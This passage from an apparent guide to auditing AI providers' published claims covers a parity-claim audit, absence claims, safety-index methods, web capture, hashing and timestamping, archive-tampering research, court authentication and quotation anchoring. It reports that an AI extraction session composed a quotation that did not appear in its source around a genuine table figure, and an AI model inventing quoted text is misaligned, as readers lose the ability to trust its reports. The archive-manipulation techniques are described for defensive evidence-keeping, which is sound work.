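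Singh registered the inclusion rule on 15 July 2026, before computing any verdict. A source qualified if it said, in prose or a table caption, that the compressed model's benchmark quality was equal to the original's or negligibly different. The rule listed trigger phrases such as "near-lossless", "negligible" and "matches". It also admitted a "recovery" of at least 98% (the compressed model's score as a share of the original's) and an explicit difference of at most one percentage point "framed as parity". Singh then took every qualifying claim from three fixed groups of sources, so he could not pick only the weak ones. This gave 17 claims, seven from research papers and the rest from model cards, company posts and technical documentation.

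Two AI sessions extracted the details, the second without access to the first one's results, and Singh settled the disagreements. He concedes that two sessions of the same model can make the same misreading, so their agreement is weak evidence.

One serious error went unnoticed until 31 July, after the first verdicts, when a review of the full sources showed that a recorded quotation did not appear in its source, a model card from Red Hat AI. The extraction had taken 98.6% from a table cell and composed the sentence "average recovery percentage across all benchmarks is 98.6%" around it. The registered rule required quotations to come from prose or a caption, so Singh excluded the claim, which reduced the number of eligible claims from 17 to 16.

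The figure was genuine, and the claim could have stayed under a rule that accepted table cells. The extractor should have recorded the cell with its row and column headings instead of inventing a sentence. A simple program that searched the source for the recorded words would have caught the mistake.

The exclusion made it unclear whether two other Red Hat cards should stay. Each gives the compressed and original models' scores in a single sentence (73.44 against 73.79 in one card, 68.69 against 68.54 in the other) without calling the difference small. On a strict reading of the rule, both cards should go, because a small difference counts only if Red Hat also presents it as parity. A permissive reading lets them stay, because Red Hat offers the compressed model as a substitute for the original, and reporting near-equal scores then amounts to claiming parity.

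In an amendment of 3 August, Singh admitted that the rule didn't settle the matter and kept both cards. Excluding them would have reduced the eligible claims from 16 to 14, and those with enough data to assess from 11 to 9. One of the assessable claims rested on a test that might have been too small, and its share of them would have risen from 9.1% to 11.1%, which would have favoured his argument. Since he already knew the results, it was sensible to choose the reading that helped him less. That doesn't show that keeping the cards was correct, but he published the numbers for both readings so that people can choose between them.

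The six Red Hat cards in the audit had the same kind of evidence, but three state a recovery percentage in prose, two put the scores side by side, and one has only the table. A rule based on wording therefore gives different results for similar evidence, which is why Singh calls 17 the minimum number of such claims.

Two other mistakes changed what the claims meant. In one paper, "negligible" described a loss on an image-captioning test, but in the first extraction the claim was judged by the size of a mathematics benchmark. Singh withdrew the resulting shortfall, the largest apparent one in the audit, because the sentence was about a different test. He had also treated differences reported in the sources as promised limits. This raised the number of claims with too small a test from one to five, until he withdrew that reading too.

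Singh archived all 17 sources and recorded their content hashes. When he fetched them again on 31 July, 15 matched. A Meta blog post can't be checked this way because two fetches seconds apart returned different data. For a page of vLLM documentation, he had no earlier hash to confirm the saved copy. Singh writes in two places that the archived sources are released with the paper, but in the section on released files he explains that a copyright review on 2 August ruled this out. The second account is more credible because he gives a reason and a date. Readers get the addresses, the hashes and a program for fetching the sources themselves.

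### Claims that something is missing

Singh's main finding is that the authors did not say in advance, in any of the 16 eligible sources, how large a difference they would tolerate. To support this, he searched the full text of all 17 archived sources, including tables, footnotes and appendices, for a fixed list of terms. "Parity" and "percentage point" never appeared. "Margin" appeared only in page-layout code and in phrases such as "by a large margin". He also recorded the closest passage, a vendor's remark that "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact", so readers can check his judgement that it sets no limit.

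A text search can miss evidence. In two of Singh's sources, the main evidence was a chart image with no numbers that a program could extract. A provider may also use a word that isn't on the list. An assessor should therefore also look through the figures and read the most relevant sections in full.

The buyer's guide from the earlier examples contains an absence claim too, that Norvale does not disclose refusal rates for languages other than English. A record of the search might look like this:

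- Documents: the system card, launch post, safety policy and API pages for Norvale 3.
- Dates: all copies saved on 5 March 2026, and the search run on the same day.
- Words: "language", "multilingual", "non-English", "translat" (to catch "translated" and "translation"), and the names of 20 widely spoken languages.
- Near miss: one sentence in the card, "Results in Spanish and Hindi were similar", with no figures.

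The guide should then say: "We found no refusal rate for a language other than English in Norvale's system card, launch post, safety policy or API pages, as saved on 5 March 2026." The original wording, "does not disclose", also covers documents that nobody searched. Writing that Norvale doesn't test in other languages would be even worse, because the near miss suggests that it does.

Zhao's rule is that a missing entry can prove a violation only if the record that should contain it is complete for the period. A system card is rarely a complete list of a company's tests, so a test's absence from the card proves little about whether the company ran it. But if Norvale had specifically promised to publish refusal rates by language in the card, their absence would show that it had broken the promise.

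The Future of Life Institute writes that no company conducts human uplift trials for the models in its index. These trials measure how much an AI model increases people's ability to cause harm. The claim goes beyond the institute's evidence, because four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey and it had only public material on them. "We found no such trials" would have been safer. The institute's reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret missing information. When they graded whistleblower protections at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that there were no reported cases of retaliation.

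### From a grade back to a passage

The AI Safety Index and the AI Transparency Atlas collect evidence in very different ways. For the Summer 2026 edition of the index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. It used system cards, policies, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and interviews, and preferred the companies' own documents where it could. On 20 April it sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

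Seven outside experts then graded the companies by domain, though not every expert graded every domain. They could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades and kept individual grades confidential. It says it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

A reader can trace a grade only part of the way back to a passage. The institute published the evidence sheets that its reviewers used, sorted by indicator, and the full survey answers. A company can edit its own web page but not the institute's copy of its survey answers. But OpenAI's C+ for Risk Assessment is an average of several people's judgements on six indicators, and nobody outside the panel can tell which passage raised or lowered it. That matters more if readers doubt the panel's neutrality. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic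 AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open-source efforts like its own.

The Transparency Atlas uses a program built by Mamirov and colleagues instead of a survey or panel. For each item on a list, the program searches the web and collects extracts with links to their sources. Three AI models then label the documentation "Detailed", "Mentioned" or "Absent", and the majority decides. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. All three AI models read the same extracts, so they all miss any document that the search misses, and "Absent" means that this search found nothing.

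Tracing a score to a passage takes fewer steps here. "Cyber Risk", for instance, is worth 5 points out of 100, and a reader with the program's output could trace those points to the label, the extracts and the links. The paper itself mostly gives totals, such as 148 of a possible 200 points lost on deception across the 50 models. Mamirov and colleagues don't describe saving or hashing the pages, so a link may lead to text that has since changed. They also mention 23 items in the text but list 36 in their table, which a reader would need to redo the sum. The Silent Updates Scorecard, by contrast, keeps a verbatim passage for each score.

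The Atlas scores how much detail a provider gives about cyber risk, so Norvale could earn all 5 points with a full and honest account of a weak test. The AI Safety Index panel tries to judge how good the testing was, which is closer to what the buyer's guide claimed, but readers can't trace that judgement to particular passages.

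## Saving a copy of the document that others can check

After deciding which claims to check, the assessor needs a copy of every document that bears on them, because the provider can change or remove the original. Saving a copy is easier than showing a suspicious reader that the assessor hasn't altered it, and most of the steps below address that suspicion.

### The capture, in order

Suppose that on 5 March 2026 the assessor finds the sentence about 980 refusals in Norvale's system card, which is a PDF. The assessor should then:

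1. Save the original bytes, meaning the PDF or HTML file exactly as Norvale's server sends it. A browser's "print to PDF" command makes a new file, and its hash won't match anyone else's copy.
2. Make a full web capture, which records everything the browser loads together with the server's headers. Headers are the lines that a server sends ahead of the content, such as the file type and sometimes the date of the last change.
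3. Take a full-length image of the document as it appears on screen. This preserves the layout and any chart whose numbers a program can't extract.
4. Extract the text into a plain file, for searching and for comparison with later versions.
5. Write down the time in UTC and the address, both as typed and after any redirects.
6. Ask at least one independent public archive to fetch its own copy, then open that copy and look for the sentence.
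7. Compute a hash of each file and get a trusted timestamp for the hashes.

A link to Norvale's "latest" card might redirect to a file with a version number in its name, and only that final address identifies the version the assessor read. Recording times in UTC prevents mistakes about the date around midnight. For example, Fortune published its article on the Astra edits at 8:12 pm Eastern time on 4 September, when it was already 5 September in UTC.

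A common mistake at the sixth step is to archive only the page that links to the card. The archive may then have no copy of the card's PDF, or only one from another month. The assessor should also submit the PDF's own address.

A PDF normally gives the same hash each time someone downloads it, until the provider replaces the file. Web pages often don't, as Singh found with the Meta blog post. For such pages, a hash of the extracted text is usually more useful for comparisons.

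### Formats for a full capture

Web archives store their captures in WARC (Web ARChive) files. ISO's *Information and documentation — WARC file format* (2016), the draft of version 1.1, defines one as a series of records, each with a short header and a block of data. A request record contains what the browser asked for, and a response record contains what the server sent back, including its headers.

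Every record must state when the capture began, in UTC, and can include a hash of the payload, which is the page or file without the server's headers. If the assessor uses the same method for both hashes, the payload hash for Norvale's card should match the hash of the PDF from the first step. If they differ, either the server sent two different files or something altered one of them.

WARC files are awkward to share because displaying them normally takes special server software. WACZ (Web Archive Collection Zipped) packs them into a ZIP file with an index, a list of pages and a manifest, so a reader can open the capture in an ordinary browser. Library of Congress' *Web Archive Collection Zipped* dates the format to January 2021. The manifest gives a hash for every file in the package, and another file should contain a hash of the manifest, so one short value covers the whole capture. Webrecorder,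 the open-source project behind WACZ, still calls the specification a draft without official standing.

For a PDF, the original file and a WARC record of the server's response are enough. A launch post with interactive charts needs a WACZ captured in a browser, because scripts may load the numbers only after the page opens.

### Public archives

A copy from a public archive is usually better evidence than the assessor's own copy, because the archive fetched the document itself and has no stake in the claim. The largest public archive is the nonprofit Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. It has saved more than a trillion pages, according to Elbsides' *'We Have Always Been at War With Eastasia'* (2026), a security talk on attacks against archives.

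The Wayback Machine's Save Page Now function saves a copy of any public web page on request. The copy's address contains the capture time as 14 digits. *Understanding Web Archiving Services and Their (Mis)Use on Social Media* (2018) gives the example 20100205062719, which means 06:27:19 UTC on 5 February 2010. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that the service limits how fast anyone can use it, but this shouldn't be a problem for an assessor with a few dozen documents.

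Perma.cc, from Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, makes permanent links for citations. In *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) tested it alongside seven other archives. They report that it requires an account and charges for links after the first ten.

An assessor who checks a document after it has been edited can use the Memento protocol to look for earlier copies. *HTTP Framework for Time-Based Access to Resource States* (Van de Sompel, Nelson and Sanderson, 2013) describes how software can request a page as it was on a given date, or request a TimeMap, which lists the stored copies. Most public archives support the protocol, according to *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019), so one program can search many of them.

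If Norvale removed its sentence on 16 March, the assessor would look in the TimeMap for the last copy before that date. Choosing from this list is safer than typing a date into an archive's address, because several archives, including the Wayback Machine, send the reader to the nearest copy they have. A request for 14 March could return the edited page from 17 March, and the assessor could tell only from the date in the new address.

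| Tool | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WACZ made in the assessor's browser | Launch posts and other pages with scripts, charts or tabs | Readers have to trust the assessor |
| Save Page Now | Any public page or PDF, as the default | Can miss content that scripts load |
| Perma.cc | Links in a report that people will cite for years | Ten free links, then a fee |
| Memento search | Finding copies that already exist | Finds only what an archive happened to save |

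### Hashes and trusted timestamps

The usual hash function is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 characters. For a file containing only the words "Hello World!" and a line break, the result begins 03ba204e. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. But a hash doesn't show when it was made. An assessor who altered the card could compute a new hash, so someone else has to confirm when the hash was made.

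One way is to use a timestamping authority that follows an internet standard called RFC 3161:

1. The assessor sends the authority the hash, but not the document.
2. The authority adds the current time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result as a small file called a token.
3. A reader computes the hash of the saved card, compares it with the one in the token, and checks the authority's signature.

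The reader has to trust the timestamp authority not to backdate tokens or lose control of its signing key. The method is old but still in use. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens*, by Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert, is a newer internet standard that builds on it.

OpenTimestamps replaces the authority with Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain. Todd, who created it, describes how it works:

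1. The assessor's software computes the hash and sends it to servers called calendars.
2. Each server combines the hashes it has received into a Merkle tree. It joins them in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains.
3. The server puts that last hash into a Bitcoin transaction, which becomes part of a dated block.
4. The assessor runs an "upgrade" command to add the path from the original hash to the block to the proof file.
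5. A reader repeats the same calculations from the saved card upwards and checks that they end at the block.

The tree keeps the cost low because many files can share one transaction. Todd gives the example of 10,000. Each file's path up that tree takes about 14 steps, because 14 doublings make room for 16,384 files. OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard* says the calendar servers are free and need no registration.

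Confirmation typically takes several hours, according to Auto Archiver's *OpenTimestamps Enricher*, the manual for a tool that timestamps web captures. Until the assessor runs the upgrade, the proof depends on the calendar server staying online, and this step is easy to forget. Bitcoin timestamps are also imprecise. Todd estimates that the error is likely two or three hours, and almost certainly less than a day. The Astra scores changed within about two hours, so a Bitcoin timestamp might not show which version came first. An RFC 3161 token would be precise enough, so it makes sense to get both.

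Either kind of timestamp proves that these exact bytes existed by a certain time. Suppose the assessor gets a timestamp on 5 March, Norvale removes a sentence from the document on 16 March, and Norvale later denies having published that sentence. The timestamp shows that the assessor didn't invent the sentence after the dispute began, but the assessor could still have forged the copy on 5 March.

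A timestamp also can't show whether the assessor timestamped other versions. A dishonest assessor could alter the card to read 890 refusals, timestamp both versions, and later produce whichever was more useful. Todd makes the same point using the example of two conflicting chat logs.

A timestamp is still useful when the provider's authorship is in doubt, because it limits who could have tampered with the file. Todd gives the example of a two-year-old copy of a defendant's website in a public archive. If the copy was timestamped when it was made, a forger would have had to break into the archive long before anyone knew of a lawsuit.

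### Showing that the provider served the file

The padlock in a browser shows visitors that they are connected to Norvale's site, but it doesn't let them prove to others what the site sent. TLSNotary (2025), a project that aims to make this possible, explains that TLS, the protocol behind the padlock, adds no lasting signature to the data. The browser and the server use a shared secret key to check that nobody has changed their messages, so a visitor who has that key can easily forge a record of the whole exchange.

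Websites could sign their pages, and an existing proposal called signed exchanges describes how, but the provider's server would have to support it. Outsiders have to narrow the gap in other ways:

| Evidence | Whom the reader has to trust |
|---|---|
| Saved file with a hash | The assessor |
| The same file with a timestamp | The assessor, but only up to the time of the timestamp |
| Capture signed by another organisation | That organisation |
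| Copy in a public archive | The archive, and the provider not to have shown it a special version |
| Matching copies in two independent archives | At least one of the two archives, and the provider not to have misled both |
| Notarised connection | That the assessor and the notary did not collude |

Saving the document in several archives is the cheapest option. The copies are independent only if different organisations run the archives and each archive fetched the document from the original source, rather than importing another archive's copy. The computer scientist David Rosenthal wrote about this kind of redundancy in DSHR's Blog (2017). In LOCKSS, a preservation system for libraries, many institutions hold the same content and repair each other's copies. Nobody controls all the copies, so even a powerful attacker would struggle to change them all.

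Comparing archived copies takes some care, because all eight archives that Kirchner and colleagues tested rewrite the code of the pages they save. This keeps links and images working at the archive's own address, but it also changes the file's hash. With the Wayback Machine, adding "id_" directly after the 14-digit timestamp in the address returns the file without these changes.

Signed captures are useful when a university or newsroom has saved the card. *WACZ Signing and Verification*, by Kreymer, Cushman and Summers, describes two kinds of signature. An anonymous signature proves only that the holder of some key signed the file. The other kind uses the type of certificate that secures websites to link the capture to an organisation's web domain, and adds an RFC 3161 timestamp. Verification software also checks that the stated creation time is within ten minutes of the timestamp. The specification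 states that neither kind guarantees anything about what the provider's server sent.

A notarised connection comes closest to proving what the provider's server sent. A third party, the notary, takes part in the connection while the assessor downloads the page. The assessor's computer and the notary's each have only part of the secret key, so neither can forge the record alone. The notary then signs the record without seeing the content. According to TLSNotary, the provider's server handles the connection as an ordinary visit, and a cautious reader can ask for signatures from several notaries.

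The technology is not yet mature enough for routine use. TLSNotary works only with TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol, and its developers withdrew earlier releases because of a security flaw. PSE's undated roadmap, *TLSNotary*, lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused and version 1.0 as planned for the second half of 2026. According to IPTF, another Ethereum project, nobody has yet made notarised connections work with encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For most assessments, saving the document in two public archives and timestamping a copy is a better use of time.

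### How an honest copy can mislead

A web page usually consists of dozens of files, and an archive may have saved them on different days. The Wayback Machine shows the capture time of the main HTML file, but it can combine that file with an image or data table saved weeks later. *Caching HTTP 404 Responses Eliminates Unnecessary Archival Replay Requests* (2022) calls this mismatch a temporal violation.

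An archived web page can combine parts saved on different dates. Suppose an archive saved the text of Norvale's launch post on 5 March and its results chart on 20 March, after a correction. A reader would see a page that Norvale never published, with nothing obviously wrong. This problem may be common. Kirchner and colleagues credit Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel with first noticing it, in their 2015 study *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented*.

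Pages built by scripts are especially risky to archive. The server first sends an almost empty page, and a script then fetches the text and numbers as separate data files, often in a format called JSON. An archive can have the right page but the wrong data, which is the problem named in the title of *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (2023). If the archive doesn't have the data, the script may request it from the provider's live site, so the reader sees today's numbers under an old date.

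Archives can also miss something that every visitor saw. In January 2012 Wikipedia covered its pages with a protest against a US copyright bill. The Wayback Machine's copy from that day shows the ordinary site, because a script displayed the protest and the archive's crawler (the program that collects pages) didn't run scripts. *Exploring the Intersections of Web Science and Accessibility* (2019) cites this as an example of how an archive can lose a historic event. Missing files are common too. *FP-Radar* (2021), a study of online tracking, could not get archived copies of 43% of the scripts it looked for.

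The location of an archive's crawler matters when a provider has regional versions of its terms of use. In the tests by Kirchner and colleagues, all 19 of the Wayback Machine's crawler addresses were in the United States, while Portugal's national archive, Arquivo.pt, fetched pages from Portugal. A European customer might therefore see terms that the Wayback Machine has never saved. Public archives also can't log in to a customer account, and they usually save a page as it first loads, with tables still hidden behind tabs.

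The assessor can compare the screenshot from the third step with the archived version on the same day, which helps to detect most of these errors. Readers can check for mixed dates later by looking at the capture times of the page's parts, which the Wayback Machine lists. PDFs avoid most of these problems because the text and charts arrive in one file.

### Deliberate changes to archived pages

In 2017 Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, in *Rewriting History*, showed that outsiders could change what people saw in the Wayback Machine without breaking into it. They found three types of weakness:

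- Some archived pages loaded content from the live web, so whoever controlled the live address could insert new material.
- The archive republished pages from unrelated sites under one address. This disabled a browser rule that normally stops one site's code from interfering with another's.
- Where the archive had no copy of part of a page, an attacker could supply one later.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on a 2011 copy of the Reuters home page. The copy loaded content from a domain that nobody owned any more, so they bought the domain and replaced headlines and pictures for everyone who viewed the copy. They then switched the attack off. Usually only the owner of a particular domain can do this, so a random forger is unlikely, but a provider owns the domains its pages depend on and could alter copies of those pages this way.

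The Internet Archive responded quickly. It added a security policy that tells browsers not to load live content into archived pages, and it began showing when each part of a page was captured. Lerner and colleagues expected the policy to block many attacks of the first type.

Kirchner and colleagues later showed that the policy did not cover some of the archive's own pages, such as error pages. A script in an archived page could open one of these in a hidden frame, use it to fetch new content, and then rewrite the page the reader saw. The researchers tested what a website's owner could do to copies of their own site, and could change old copies in seven of the eight archives.

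Another trick worked on all eight archives. Suppose Norvale publishes its launch post with a script that changes "98%" to "95%" and a security policy that blocks the script. Visitors to the live site see 98%. An archive drops the policy when it republishes the page, so the script runs and the archived copy shows 95%. Norvale could then deny ever claiming more than 95%.

A website's owner can also recognise an archive's crawler and send it a different page. The Wayback Machine's crawlers all came from a network registered to the Internet Archive, and the researchers had seen all 19 of their addresses after saving 21 pages. Sending different content this way leaves no trace in the archived code. It also works for PDFs, whereas the script-based tricks need a web page.

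The researchers attacked only copies of their own sites, and nothing in their paper suggests that an AI provider has used such an attack. They reported their findings to the eight archives in April 2025, and seven replied. Perma.cc released several fixes. The Internet Archive and archive.today acknowledged the findings and began discussing defences.

An assessor can compare the archived page with a screenshot taken at about the same time to detect a problem without finding the hidden script. If the two differ, one of them is unreliable, and the original HTML will often show which. A provider could still change an archived copy months later, so it is worth reopening the copy before publishing the assessment.

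### The state of public archives in 2025 and 2026

News publishers are increasingly blocking web archives because they fear that AI companies will use the archived articles as training data. Lozo (2026), in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, cited Wired's count of 241 such sites, including those of 23 news organisations. In June, Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reported that Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, had found more than 340 local news sites in the United States limiting the archive's access.

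Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, objected to publishers' blocks on archiving in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). Publishers have a legitimate interest in controlling how companies use their articles, but the blocks also affect assessors, because the best evidence of an undisclosed edit is often a press report. An assessor who relies on a press report needs saved copies of both the report and the provider's page.

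AI providers' pages have so far been easier to capture. A web archive saved at least six copies of the Astra launch post on the day of its release. Providers want people to read their system cards, so they have less reason than a newspaper to keep archives out. A provider can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, but that might not stop the archives. Kirchner and colleagues found that they either didn't fetch the file or ignored it. A provider could still block crawlers by technical means, and a check meant to stop bots can block an archive by accident. The archive may then save only an error message or a test that asks visitors to prove they are human, which is why the sixth step includes opening the copy.

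Archives can also fail. In October 2024, attackers stole a database with 31 million users' login details from the Internet Archive and defaced its home page. The Wayback Machine was offline for several days, and when it returned, users could not save new pages. An assessor who wanted to save a system card that week would have needed another archive.

The most serious dispute concerns archive.today, which also uses addresses such as archive.is and archive.ph. Nobody has publicly established who runs it. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the site began directing traffic at a small blog to overload it. While Wikipedia's editors were discussing whether to keep using the site, they learned that it had altered some of its archived pages. These were copies of a third party's blog post connected with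 the site's feud with the blog, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today*. The editors decided to phase out the site, which English Wikipedia had used almost 700,000 times.

Archive.today was the only service whose old copies Kirchner and colleagues could not change from outside, because it removes all scripts, but this did not protect the copies from the service's own operator. Michael Nelson, one of Memento's designers, had warned of this kind of failure in a written commentary on one of his talks, published on DSHR's Blog (2020). He wrote that people treat the Wayback Machine and similar services as a "neutral arbiter of the web's history" and are unprepared for an archive that is wrong or malicious.

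An assessor shouldn't use an archive.today copy as the only evidence for a quotation. If no other archive has a copy, the assessor should say so and look for other support, such as a news article that quoted the same words at the time.

### Copyright and use in court

Copyright applies to provider documents even when they are free to read. Quoting a few sentences to assess them is normally lawful, as fair use in the US and under quotation exceptions in EU countries and the UK. Republishing a whole 200-page system card is riskier. When deciding whether copying is fair use, US courts consider its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. An assessor could argue that the purpose is criticism and that nobody sells system cards, but copying the entire document would weigh against fair use.

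The safest practice is to publish the quotation, the hash and the capture details, link to a public archive's copy, and keep the full files for reviewers who ask. Readers with their own copy of the document can check it against the hash. Singh's copyright review led to a similar arrangement. The assessor should keep the files even if an archive has the document, because the Internet Archive can remove pages at a site owner's request.

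A court first has to decide whether an archived page is authentic, meaning that it is what the party presenting it claims. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a federal appeals court accepted pages from the Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive's office manager had testified about how the archive works and compared the printouts with its records.

In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), however, another federal appeals court held that a judge could not simply accept an archived page as reliable when no witness had authenticated it. The Internet Archive offers a standard affidavit for this purpose, but it confirms only that a printout matches the archive's records. The party using the page still has to persuade the court that the provider's site looked like that at the time.

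Careful records also help show that the assessor's own copies are authentic. Under Rule 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify in writing that a digital copy is authentic, typically because its hash matches the original's. The other side can still challenge the certificate. In the EU, a timestamp from an officially approved ("qualified") provider has a stronger legal effect, because courts presume that its date is accurate and that the data hasn't changed since. An opponent has to prove otherwise. The presumption doesn't cover who wrote the document.

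## Tying each claim to an exact passage

After saving a copy, the assessor can fill in the anchor, the field of the evidence record that leads readers back to the source passage. The archived copy never changes, so the anchor should lead to exactly the words quoted, and any mismatch is the assessor's mistake. A program can also use the anchor to find the passage in a later version of the document. It can search more loosely there, because the provider may have edited the passage, but it must report every difference it finds.

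### Ways to point at a passage

The standards body W3C defines several kinds of pointer, called selectors, in its Web Annotation model. The most useful for prose is the TextQuoteSelector, which stores the exact words, a snippet of the text just before them (the prefix) and a snippet just after (the suffix).

The prefix and suffix identify which passage is meant when the same words occur more than once. In Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, the heading "Training data and process" appears in the table of contents and again above the section. The heading is followed by a page number in the contents and by a paragraph about training data in the body, so the suffix shows which one the assessor meant.

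A TextPositionSelector stores only two character counts, one for the start of the passage and one for the end. Counting starts at 0, before the first character, so "start 4, end 7" in the alphabet selects "efg". The selector copies no text, which helps when copyright is a concern, but W3C warns that it is "very brittle". If the provider adds one word on the first page, every later position is wrong.

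Page and section numbers are easier for human readers, but a new paragraph on page 3 can push a sentence from page 62 to page 63. PDF software may also count the cover as page 1 when the printed numbering doesn't. Section numbers stay the same when the layout changes, but not when the document is reorganised, and they rarely carry over from one model's card to the next. In the card for Fable 5, Anthropic discusses a test called Vending-Bench in Section 8.17.6. In the card for Fable 5.1, published less than three months later, Section 8.17 is about healthcare and ends at 8.17.2.

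Browsers also support text fragments, which put the quoted words in the link itself. The draft specification *Text Fragments* gives the format as `#:~:text=`, followed by an optional prefix, the start of the passage, an optional end and an optional suffix. A link to the sentence about Norvale's refusals could end in `#:~:text=Norvale%203%20refused%20980`. Commas and hyphens have special meanings in this format, so "1,000" becomes "1%2C000".

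According to Web Platform DX's *Scroll to text fragment*, Chrome has supported text fragment links since February 2020, Safari since October 2022 and Firefox since October 2024. These links can highlight the wrong passage if the assessor includes too few words. web.dev's *Boldly link where no one has linked before* shows a link shortened to single words that highlights an earlier passage containing the same word. If the words are no longer on the page, the browser opens the page at the top without a warning. Text fragments are therefore convenient for readers but shouldn't be the only anchor.

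| Pointer | What it can survive | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words with prefix and suffix | The passage moving elsewhere | A change to the quoted words |
| Character position | Changes after the passage | Any change in length before it |
| Page number | Small edits | Text moving to another page |
| Section number | A new page layout | Renumbered sections |
| Text fragment | The passage moving on the same page | A change to the words in the link |
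| Path through the page's code, such as "second table, third row" | Changes of wording | A new table, row or paragraph before it |

Because pointers break in different ways, annotation tools store several together. Hypothesis, an open-source tool for adding notes to web pages, is a good example. The developer csillag (2013), in *Fuzzy Anchoring*, describes how it saved a path through the page's code, a character position, and the exact words with 32 characters on either side. To find a passage again, it tried up to four methods:

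1. It followed the path and checked that the words there matched the saved ones.
2. If that failed, it went to the character position and made the same check.
3. Next it looked for the prefix near the expected position and for the suffix after it, allowing small differences in both, and compared the text between them with the saved words.
4. As a last resort, it searched for any text similar enough to the saved words.

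Annotation tools are designed to keep a note attached when the page changes, but an assessor mostly wants to know that the page changed. If the recorded character position leads to one sentence and the exact words to another, an annotation tool such as Hypothesis can select the better match without alerting the user. An assessor should record the disagreement, since either the document has changed or the record contains an error.

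### Matching a quotation, step by step

The same basic procedure works for checking a quotation against the archived copy and for finding it in a later version. A short program can do every step except the last.

First, the program should extract the text page by page and remove page numbers, running headers and lists of links, because these can interrupt a sentence that crosses a page break. The assessor should record the extraction tool and its version, since tools can order columns and footnotes differently.

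**2. Normalise the quotation and the document in the same way.** Normalising means removing differences that don't affect the wording:

- Replace every run of spaces and line breaks with one space, and delete invisible characters. The title page of the Fable 5.1 card contains a zero-width space, which a reader can't see but which makes an exact search fail.
- Split ligatures, which are single characters that stand for two letters, such as "ﬁ" for "fi". The common Unicode setting for this, NFKC, also turns a raised 2 into an ordinary one, so 10² becomes 102. The program has to deal with raised numbers first.
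- Rejoin words that a hyphen divides at the end of a line. "Comple-tions" should lose its hyphen but "single-message" should keep it, so the program should try both forms.
- Convert curly quotation marks to straight ones and the various dashes to a plain hyphen.

The program also needs to keep the original text and record where in it each normalised character came from. Otherwise it can't show a reviewer the passage as the provider published it.

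**3. Search for an exact match.** If there is only one, the program records its page and position and stops.

**4. Choosing among repeated passages.** The program compares the text around each match with the stored prefix and suffix. If two matches still fit equally well, it passes both to a person. W3C says software should treat the selector as pointing to all of them, which is reasonable for a comment, but evidence for a claim needs to point to one exact passage.

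**5. Approximate matching is the fallback, with a stated limit.** Edit distance is the fewest single characters you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. A sensible starting limit is an edit distance of 5% of the quotation's length, rounded down, which allows two changes in a quotation of 59 characters and none in one shorter than 20.

**6. The program must not accept a match if any of the words most likely to change the meaning differ.** These include numbers, units, model names, limits such as "up to" and "fewer than", negations such as "not" and "without", and words that set the strength of a promise, such as "will" and "may".

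**7. A person reviews every other case.** The reviewer should see the stored and new passages side by side. If the program found nothing, the reviewer searches by hand, because the provider may have changed the passage by more than the limit allows. Hypothesis calls notes that no longer match any passage "orphaned" (arti_walker, 2017, *Showing Orphaned Annotations*). An assessor should keep the record of an orphaned quotation, because the provider may have withdrawn the passage.

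Clear matching rules matter more here than clever ones. When Hypothesis later replaced its matching software, one goal was for its own staff to understand what the "fuzzy" part does. Hypothesis reasoned that an imperfect method should at least be predictable. Readers of an assessment also need to understand how passages were matched, so the assessor should publish the normalisation rules and the limit along with the results.

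Normalisation can erase differences that matter. *SEER* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can copy out the words that express emotion in a transcript, removes all punctuation before comparing texts. That is harmless for emotional words, but in a system card it would make "98.0" identical to "980" and "1.5" identical to "15".

### Why approximate matching is dangerous

Edit distance measures how many characters changed, which has little to do with how much the meaning changed. The table shows three real corrections from the changelog of Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and three invented edits.

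| Edit | Distance | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "behaviour" to "behavior" (real) | 1 | None |
| "0.01%" to "0.1%" (invented) | 1 | The rate is ten times higher |
| "980" to "890" of 1,000 (invented) | 2 | The refusal rate falls by nine points |
| "max effort" to "high effort" (real) | 4 | The result belongs to a different test setting |
| Deleting "not" and the space after it (invented) | 4 | The sentence means the opposite |
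| "Mythos" to "Fable" (real) | 6 | The result belongs to a different configuration |

No limit can separate the harmless edits from those that change the meaning. Even a one-character limit accepts the tenfold change in the rate along with the change in spelling. A 5% limit allows the loss of "not" from any quotation of 80 characters or more. A limit of zero avoids the danger, but a person would then have to check every change from British to American spelling.

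Errors in AI-written medical answers follow a similar pattern. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined 59 expert-confirmed errors in answers about European heart guidelines. Wrong numerical thresholds made up 42.4% of the errors, and changes to the strength or logic of a recommendation made up 23.7%. Only 10.2% were made-up attributions. The study looked at answers, not quotations, but its results support checking numbers and qualifying words separately from overall similarity.

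### A worked example: one sentence and one table cell

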